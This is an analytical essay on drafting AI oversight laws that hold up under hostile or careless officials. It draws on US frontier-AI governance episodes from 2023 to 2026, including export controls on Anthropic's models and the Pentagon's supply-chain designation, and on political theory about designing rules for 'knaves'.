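# Designing AI oversight rules that stay safe under a hostile or careless future implementer

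## Who drafts AI oversight rules and who ends up applying them

An AI oversight rule is a legal requirement that gives a public authority some knowledge of what AI developers build, or some control over it. Legislators, officials and researchers have proposed a great many such rules since 2023, mostly for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The common types are these:

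- A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell an authority certain facts, such as the start of a large training run, a worrying test result or an accident.
- An audit brings in an outside examiner to check what the developer has done.
- A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model.
- An emergency order is a government order to suspend or restrict a model because of an urgent danger.

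Officials applying AI oversight rules have to decide whether a report deserves a second look, whether an auditor is competent, and whether a danger is urgent. The drafter of the rule (a legislature, an agency, or the author of a proposal) seldom makes these decisions. They fall to the implementer, usually an agency or an executive official who may take office years later. The design problem is to write rules that do limited damage under a malicious implementer and still work under an inattentive one.

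### Why drafters and implementers are different people

The split is partly constitutional in the United States, where Congress writes statutes and the executive branch carries them out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court barred Congress from assigning the execution of a law to an officer whom Congress can remove. A senator who sponsors an AI bill can later hold hearings and argue over budgets, but cannot sign the orders that carry it out.

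Elections further separate the people who draft a law from the people who apply it. A statute with no expiry date stays in force until another statute repeals it, while a president serves four years at a time. If Congress passes a law in 2027, three presidential elections will take place by the end of 2036, and the law's drafters can't know the result of any of them.

Drafters inside the executive branch leave their jobs too. Dean Ball was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, and has since left government, according to a Hoover Institution biographical note. By 2026 he was commenting from outside on how officials handled new models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

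The office assigned to carry out a plan can also be eliminated. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines why, what, who and how to govern in five American proposals. One of them, OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk, gave part of the work to the company's Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded. A legislature writing rules for an agency it doesn't run should expect even less continuity than a company assigning work to its own team.

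Narayanan and colleagues define a proposal's assumptions as the conditions it presumes to be true, and they warn that a false assumption shared by many proposals could undermine whole frameworks. The assumption that implementers will be cooperative and competent seems to be of that kind. Another of their five cases shows how easily a proposal can make it. "Zero Trust AI Governance", a 2023 plan by three civil society groups (Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center), is named after the computer security practice of verifying every user of a network and trusting nobody by default. The plan applies this suspicion to AI companies, which would have to demonstrate compliance at every stage and open their data to independent auditors. But it places a good deal of trust in enforcers, relying on federal agencies to enforce the law and on the Federal Trade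 Commission to keep competition healthy.

### Hostile and careless implementers

A hostile implementer uses or withholds a rule's powers for ends the drafters would reject. This definition depends on the drafters' purposes rather than the official's character, so it covers both a corrupt official and an honest one who thinks the law is a mistake and was elected for saying so. The honest official can ask the legislature to repeal the law. The problem begins when that official achieves the effect of repeal, or of a quite different law, without anyone voting on it.

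A careless implementer means no harm but lacks the skill, staff or attention to apply the rule well. The institution is often more at fault than the person. After a confused few weeks of federal reactions to new models, Bailey (2026) wrote in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the United States could not reliably assess a frontier model's risk, had not settled on a procedure for responding, and lacked an institution designed for either job. Well-meaning officials in that position will make bad decisions and overlook problems.

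Both kinds of implementer can fail in two directions. Overreach is using a power where the drafters would not have wanted it used. Neglect is failing to use a power, or to enforce a duty, where they would have. Suppose a law requires developers to report serious incidents within three days, and lets an agency director suspend any model that endangers the public. Four invented cases cover the possibilities:

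- Hostile overreach: a developer's chief executive has paid for advertisements against the president. The director digs out a trivial incident report and suspends the company's model three weeks before the election.
- Hostile neglect: a developer reports that its model helped an intruder shut down a water plant. The company is a political ally, so the director files the report and does nothing.
- Careless overreach: the agency's last chemist left in the spring. The director misreads a high score on a general chemistry test as proof that a model can design nerve agents, and suspends a system that hospitals use to check drug interactions.
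- Careless neglect: the water-plant report arrives in a mailbox that nobody has opened since the agency reorganised.

When a report goes unanswered, a developer, journalist or judge cannot easily tell whether the director chose to ignore it or never knew there was anything to answer. Motive is also hard to prove in cases of overreach, because a hostile director will always cite safety. A rule that depends on proving bad faith will therefore rarely work. Drafters do better to attach consequences to things an outsider can observe, such as a missed deadline or an order issued without evidence.

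Implementers don't always fit just one of these categories. The same director may suspend an enemy's model and shelve an ally's report, and a hostile director can understaff the agency and let careless subordinates neglect its work.

### How guarding against one failure invites the other

Drafters can guard against overreach by making a power harder to use, for example by requiring more signatures, a written finding, a hearing or a judge's approval in advance. Each step gives an honest official a chance to stop a bad order, but it also adds a point where a good order can stall because an official is busy or timid.

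A little arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diligent official approves an emergency order 90% of the time when the danger is real, a careless official does so 60% of the time, and officials facing a pretext go along with it half the time. Suppose also that officials decide independently of one another. If one official approves with probability *p*, three officials all approve with probability *p*³, and at least one of the three approves with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The chance that an order goes out is then:

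| Situation | One official decides | Three must all agree | Any one of three may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, diligent officials | 90% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Real danger, careless officials | 60% | 22% | 94% |
| Pretext | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Requiring officials to agree unanimously before acting cuts the number of abusive orders to a quarter of what it was. When officials are careless, it also leaves nearly four in five real dangers unanswered. Letting any one official act alone means almost all real dangers get a response, but it also lets most pretexts through.

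The weakness in this calculation is its assumption that signers decide independently. Three officials who all answer to the same president will tend to approve or refuse together, so the extra signatures protect less against a hostile president than the table implies, yet collecting them takes just as much time in a real emergency. Judging how much protection a signature rule gives requires knowing whom each signer has to please, not just how many must sign.

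The conflict between preventing abuse and preventing neglect is sharpest when drafters adjust only how hard a power is to use. They can also limit what an order may contain or how long it may last, without slowing down short, narrow orders. And they can specify what happens if no official acts, which discourages neglect without expanding anyone's powers. These measures have drawbacks, but they don't simply reduce one risk by increasing the other.

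### Graceful degradation as an aim for policy

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, published in the magazine Asterisk in spring 2026, states the goal clearly and borrows the idea of graceful degradation from systems engineering. A system degrades gracefully if it keeps doing the most important part of its job when a component fails, and loses performance in steps rather than all at once. The essay's example is an aeroplane that lands after an engine fails. A brittle system can work equally well when nothing is broken, but the failure of one part stops it working entirely.

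AI policy relies on a cooperative executive branch, and that cooperation may fail. The Biden administration used voluntary commitments, reporting requirements that agencies imposed, purchasing guidance and technical staff at bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration favours deregulation but has also worked mainly through executive action. All of these measures depend on whoever runs the executive branch. The essay's main evidence of how little can survive a handover is President Trump's revocation in January 2025 of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

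An essayist in *Asterisk* argues that good policy should be "somewhat user-agnostic", meaning written "in the knowledge that one's allies will not be in power forever". James Madison made a similar point in *Federalist* No. 10 in 1787: "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." *Liberty by Design* goes further than the essayist and asks designers of AI governance to assume that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

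The engineering analogy fits neglect better than overreach, because a dead engine only stops pushing. Computer scientists distinguish a crash fault, in which a machine stops working, from a Byzantine fault, in which it keeps running and may send false or malicious messages. They find Byzantine faults harder to guard against. A hostile implementer who suspends a critic's model is a Byzantine fault. A backup that takes over when an agency fails to act doesn't help when the agency is issuing orders. The essay doesn't make this distinction. It presents its examples as buffers against executive overreach, but its whistleblower example is largely about a department that stalls.

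As a remedy, the essay proposes writing duties and capacities into statute and spreading authority beyond the executive, for instance by giving Congress and state attorneys general their own technical expertise. The essayist admits that spreading authority can slow a future administration that wants to deploy good policy quickly, and that some state and congressional experiments will be foolish. The essayist accepts these drawbacks because nobody yet knows the risks of AI well enough to fix the right division of labour in advance. That argument is reasonable for slow work such as gathering evidence and setting standards, but weaker for emergencies, where the delay may cause all the harm.

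Some people in the field reject the user-agnostic stance altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), an openly partisan article, calls it "appeasement at best" to judge policy proposals apart from what it regards as an assault on democracy by President Trump and Silicon Valley. The article has a sound point in that drafters know who will first apply a law that takes effect today, and they ignore that information if they treat all future implementers alike. But later officials will apply the law too, and a rule fitted closely to one president's vices may suit the next president's badly. The Asterisk essay seems about right in using the current administration's conduct as its main example while insisting that the risks are not unique to it.

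### The legal terms

How well a rule survives a change of implementer depends heavily on its legal form. A federal statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto by a two-thirds vote of each house. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* noted before the November 2026 midterm elections that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a moratorium on state AI laws by the normal route. The same hurdle protects an existing statute, because repealing it takes another statute.

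An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Outsiders usually cannot enforce an order. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes a 2026 order under which developers can choose to let the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before their "trusted partners" receive them. The order set no comment period or hearing, and it states that it creates no enforceable right, "substantive or procedural".

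Congress often passes a statute in general terms and tells an agency to fill in the detail by regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must normally publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons for the final text. Repealing a regulation normally takes the same steps, so a new administration can't do it quickly, though it can decline to enforce the regulation.

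Judicial review is a court's power to examine an agency's actions. A court can strike down an action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority or that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned or unsupported by evidence. It can also order an agency to do something the law plainly requires. Courts are much more reluctant to review a decision not to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed such decisions to be unreviewable unless Congress has supplied standards for judging them. By default, American law therefore protects better against agency overreach than against neglect, and drafters who want courts to review inaction have to say so in the statute.

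Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate some aspect of AI, and a state law that conflicts with federal law gives way. The legal publication Lawfare notes that preempting state AI regulation would require action by Congress. A president can still pressure states in other ways, such as attaching conditions to federal money, and leave their lawmaking "legally available, yet practically discouraged". State law gives drafters a second source of AI oversight, which preemption removes.

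Drafters can guard against a hostile or careless implementer by limiting discretion and the content of orders, creating rights to challenge an order, specifying what happens when an official stays silent, making duties take effect automatically, and dividing power among several bodies. The record of American AI oversight since 2023 gives a first indication of which of these safeguards were missing.

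## What happened when American AI oversight changed hands, 2023 to 2026

Neither the Biden administration nor the second Trump administration had a federal statute written for frontier models, so both relied partly on powers in older laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. The record shows how officials used several of those powers, but it covers only about three years and mostly concerns one company, so it is limited evidence about oversight powers in general.

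### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed agencies, but it also placed duties on companies. A developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the results of its safety tests, and how it protected the model's weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run a copy.) Biden based these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950 that lets presidents steer industry towards national defence.

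Agencies carried out much of the order. In October 2024 the White House announced that they had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major models. The reporting duty took longer to implement. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, did not propose a regulation requiring quarterly reports until September 2024, and had not finished it when Biden left office.

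Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A finished regulation would have taken longer to undo, but it would not have guaranteed the reports if Trump had chosen not to enforce it.

After the order ended, the Trump administration kept the institute testing models but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's AI order of June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's. In this handover, at least, staff and testing skills lasted better than written duties.

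Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and every drafter of an executive order knows that a successor can revoke it, so the revocation was neither overreach nor neglect. For developers, though, it had the same effect as complete neglect, because no official was asking for the reports any more.

### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In February 2026, contract talks collapsed between the Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control autonomous weapons.

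In social media posts on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), noted that neither man cited a legal authority. The Defense Department cited two in letters dated 3 March, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

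One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. Congress defined the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting such a system, for instance by hiding a malicious function in it. Just Security, a legal publication, found no public record of the Pentagon designating any company under this provision before. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Trump signed in December 2018. It normally gives a company 30 days to respond, as Mondaq explains, although an agency head can act first by declaring the matter urgent. Quartz (2026) describes both laws as designed to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

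The government disclosed little of its reasoning. Hegseth told lawmakers that the decision rested partly on a departmental risk analysis and on advice from senior staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The timing counts against this explanation, since Hegseth announced the designation as soon as the talks failed. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes senators who called the government's position "incoherent" because it was also threatening to force Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act. That threat also counts against the explanation, since officials who feared sabotage would hardly force the company they suspected to supply them. The Pentagon had a fair reason to avoid a supplier that wanted a veto over lawful military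 uses, but it could have bought from another company instead.

The designation therefore looks like hostile overreach, since officials used a defence against sabotage to win a dispute over contract terms. The threat also shows how broadly officials can apply one old statute. Biden's officials used the Defense Production Act to ask for safety reports, and less than three years later their successors cited it as a way to take a company's product on the government's terms.

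The narrow scope of section 3252 limited the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* records that Hegseth's announcement had barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. When the formal letter arrived, Anthropic wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts, which left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Trump's separate instruction to civilian agencies did not depend on that statute, and the Congressional Research Service reports that agencies acted on it. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the section 3252 designation in late March. The company challenged the other designation in an appeals court in Washington, and the department later reaffirmed it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court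 told*.

### Executive Order 14409 and its disclaimer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their systems. According to Tech Policy Press, officials began planning federal oversight of such models, and some publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

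Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to complete two main tasks on frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A group of agencies was to design the voluntary framework for early government access to such models.

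Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only powers that section 3 might have created, although many readers took it as a promise that Washington would not license AI. Section 5 contains a clause, standard in executive orders, that preserves every authority other laws give to agencies, including Commerce's powers under the export statutes.

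A disclaimer that also covered export controls would not have given developers much more security, because Trump could have withdrawn it at any time and only Congress can take away a power it has granted.

### Two models offline for eighteen days

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to vetted organisations for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

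Herrera and Nolan trace what followed to a call on 11 June about an unrelated subject, during which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies had phoned officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models early in the afternoon of 12 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that officials cited an undefined national security concern and that Anthropic asked what it was. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

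Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered every foreign user, including many people living in America and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The company could not check its users' nationality, so the export rule led it to cut off everyone, including Americans.

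The law fit the letter's restrictions poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The regulations control the "release" of technology, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. Fable users see only the model's answers, not its code or weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

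The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less dismissive. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thought that a model's advice on building a cyberattack might qualify. That argument supports restricting dangerous answers better than it supports banning all foreign use. Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology. Trump had signed that law too, but in 2018 nobody was selling public access to an AI model that could write cyberattacks, so changed circumstances separated the law's drafters from its implementers as much as politics did.

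On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome an uneasy truce.

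#### The case that the action was justified

Export controls exist to address this kind of danger. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with filters, so a serious weakness in the filters would have given the public those abilities. Mayer Brown criticizes the letter's worldwide reach but accepts that the public record gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

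The warning also came from a credible source, Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to invent a problem with Anthropic's product. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei declined and that officials acted "reluctantly". In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

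Officials had some grounds for distrust before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, summarising Washington Post reporting, say that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This history makes it less likely that the White House was just using a phone call as a pretext.

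#### The case that it was arbitrary or retaliatory

Anthropic's strongest evidence is technical. The company reran the tests in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked only the kind of questions defenders normally ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Commerce's own review before the release had raised no significant concerns. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

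The danger does not easily explain the breadth of the order. Axios notes that Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the controls mainly added restrictions for allies and for foreigners living in the United States. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, reprinted in News Times (2026), Lutnick imposed the restrictions "until further notice" and gave no basis for them.

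Since Lutnick's letter set no condition for lifting the controls, officials supplied their own:

- On 12 June one told Axios, for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems.
- On 13 June Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.
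- By 15 June a source familiar with the administration's thinking was telling Axios that, if jailbreaks proved impossible to prevent, the answer might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

The evidence of retaliation is mostly circumstantial. Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication for throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking skills, though an official told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos. Asked by Axios (2026) whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," and praised Amodei's manner at the G7 summit. There is also evidence against retaliation. A White House official said that the Pentagon quarrel was unrelated, and the administration lifted the controls within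 three weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. Yet the voluntary framework did not exist on 12 June, and agencies still had seven weeks to design it. Anthropic says it told the government about the release in advance and received explicit approval.

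#### What remains unknown

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The most important ones still have no full public answer:

- Which technical evaluations supported the finding of an unacceptable risk, and who carried them out?
- Did Commerce judge other companies' models by the same standard?
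- What criteria did it use for restoring access, and who made the decision?

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a partial account at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the same body that had reportedly praised the safeguards. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said the law required none to do so. The State, Defense and Energy departments would all have had a say in an ordinary export licence application.

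The June action seems to have overreached in scope, even if some response was warranted. The drafters of the 2018 statute wanted a fast way to control dangerous new technology, but they are much less likely to have wanted one official to switch off a commercial product for Americans by citing foreign spies, with no stated evidence or end date. It is less clear whether the implementer was hostile or careless. The 90-minute deadline and the need to exempt Anthropic's own foreign staff two weeks later suggest haste. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described departing White House advisers and a feud between Bessent and the national cyber director over who should lead, which would also fit carelessness.

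BIS was also showing signs of neglect elsewhere. S&P Global reports that it had added no entity to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by one think tank's count. Members of both parties asked whether BIS should spend more effort on general rules, and Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security.

### Approval by request

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration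 had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

The government used no formal power, so the request is hard to call overreach in the strict sense. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor, and Kessler soon made the connection explicit. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution, S&P Global reports. The disclaimer in section 3(c) was still in force and accurate, since the pressure came from the export statute, but developers were asking permission anyway.

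A request also leaves less for outsiders to examine than an order does. Anthropic could publish its objections to Lutnick's letter, and one of its customers could sue over the letter. A company that agrees to a request to wait has no decision to challenge, and it has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people who asked.

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials were still withholding it in early November, according to The Information's article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

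Executive Order 14409 asks agencies to design the framework but does not require them to publish it. Keeping it secret therefore breaks no rule, but it prevents outsiders from judging how officials use it. Conner, who also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, gives a hypothetical example there in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this. Neglect would be just as hard to detect, because outsiders do not know which tests the agencies are supposed to run.

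The commitments that followed are public but still voluntary. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

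It is too early to classify the accord as overreach or neglect. Its dates at least give outsiders something to check, which the August framework does not. But a company that misses the December deadline will have broken a promise but no law, and the administration will decide whether to overlook the lapse or send an export letter.

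## How much discretion to leave to an implementer nobody can predict

The export statutes behind the letter of June 2026 gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a great deal of discretion, meaning room to choose how to apply them. A narrower statute might have prevented some of the excess, but it might also have left a more careful secretary unable to act in a worse emergency. Philosophers, constitution-writers and economists have worked on this trade-off for nearly three centuries, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give the worst official who might take office.

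### The case for assuming the worst

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man in it "a knave" who pursues only his private interest, and should arrange things so that even knaves serve the public. Hume admitted that the maxim is "false in fact" but thought it sound in politics, because people will do things for a party that they would be ashamed to do for themselves, and their own side will always approve. An official who suspends an AI model made by a company that the president's supporters dislike can count on that approval.

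*The Federalist No. 51* (1788), probably by James Madison, argues that each branch of government should have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. It warns of both neglect and overreach with an absolute veto, which an executive might lack the firmness to use on ordinary occasions and which "might be perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones. The Constitution instead gives the president a limited veto, which two-thirds of each house can override.

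In *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed that political theory ask how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers" cannot do too much damage, a question that covers both hostile and careless implementers. He thought writers since Plato had been wrong to start by asking who should rule, which naturally led them to answer that the best or wisest should. In an Economist article, *From the archives* (1988), he wrote that the best device known so far was a constitution that lets a majority vote the government out. But an election every four years comes too late to do much for a company that has 90 minutes to withdraw its models, or for people exposed to a danger that an agency ignores for a month.

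The economists Brennan and Buchanan give the most careful defence of Hume's maxim in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. They compare a constitution to a building contract. A customer picks a builder with a good reputation, then hires a lawyer to write the contract as if the builder were a rogue. This is consistent, because the contract only matters if the builder turns out badly.

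Brennan and Buchanan also argue that the average official is a poor guide to the average harm, because harm tends to grow faster than conduct worsens. Suppose one official in two gives exactly the right order, the other overshoots by 0.3 on some scale, and harm equals the square of the error. The average overshoot of 0.15 would cause harm of 0.0225, but the average harm is half of 0.3², or 0.045, which is twice as much. A drafter who plans for the average official will therefore set limits that are too loose. This argument supports designing for someone worse than average, but not for the worst official imaginable. Brennan and Buchanan claim only that the right assumption lies somewhat closer to the worst case than the evidence about typical conduct would suggest, and they acknowledge that a strict rule will sometimes stop a well-meaning official from doing good.

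### What worst-case rules cost

In *The Constitution of Risk*, the law professor Adrian Vermeule rejects worst-case design as a general method. He argues that official abuse "should not be minimized, but rather optimized", because eliminating it would require eliminating powers whose benefits exceed the harm from misusing them. Ensuring that an agency can never suspend a model on a pretext would probably mean denying it the power to suspend models at all.

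In the chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule sorts the objections to precautions by how a precaution can go wrong. Three of them matter most for AI oversight:

- Futility: the precaution fails when officials most want to evade it. Courts sometimes require clear permission from Congress before a president uses an emergency power, but judges who fear the consequences of saying no have often found "clear" permission in vague statutes.
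- Jeopardy: the precaution works but increases a different risk. Alexander Hamilton objected that a ban on peacetime armies, meant to protect liberty, would leave the country open to invasion.
- Perversity: the precaution increases the very risk it was meant to reduce. Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless ever-larger majorities of legislators renew them. Vermeule replies that legislators might then grant the powers more casually, because they know a harder vote is coming.

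The events of 2026 support the futility objection in part, since officials without a licensing power turned to export and procurement laws. Leaving a power out of an AI law doesn't stop an implementer from using a similar power in an older law. The substitute may also be worse. An export control that covers every foreign national is a clumsy way to fix one jailbreak, and a purpose-built power with limits could have done less damage. *A simple model of AI governance*, a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts a larger version of the same reaction. The writer trusts AI companies more than any administration, but would give the federal government some control because the writer expects a government with no say over AI to "lunge and take over the whole thing".

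Vermeule's alternative is what the economist Albert Hirschman called the "mature position", which is to weigh the risks of acting and of not acting, and guard against both as far as possible. In the review *A Fox in the Hedges*, the law professor Jonathan Turley says he is "highly skeptical" of both main propositions of Vermeule's book. The mature position is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how likely each risk is, and a drafter in 2026 has little basis for estimating the chance that the commerce secretary of 2034 will be hostile. Somebody also has to do the weighing, and if the drafter leaves it until the emergency, the official whose judgment is in doubt will decide how much abuse is optimal.

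The futility objection is also weaker than it seems, because limits that officials can partly evade still have some effect, as the narrow wording of section 3252 did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vermeule accepts that a balanced assessment will sometimes recommend a strict precaution in a particular place. So he disagrees with Brennan and Buchanan only about how far a drafter should plan for the worst case. The economics of delegation gives a way to calculate that.

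### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

Another criticism is that assuming people have bad character makes them behave worse. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the economist Bruno Frey argued that outside controls weaken, or "crowd out", a person's own motive to behave well. He pointed to Swiss cantons, where citizens with more direct say over public decisions evaded less tax. That is a correlation, and cantons differ in other ways.

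Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in a laboratory and gave one member of each pair, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give up any number of them, and the other player, the principal, received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum of 10 or leave the agent free. A purely selfish agent would give 10 points under the minimum and nothing without it. On average, agents gave 23 points when left free and 17.5 under the minimum. With a minimum of 20 points, the difference almost disappeared. A low minimum seems to have offended generous agents without getting much out of selfish ones.

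Later work weakens the result. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times and reported in 2012 that control did have hidden costs, but that these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. The experiments also used students dividing points, so the result may not apply to an agency director with a legal staff and a career to protect.

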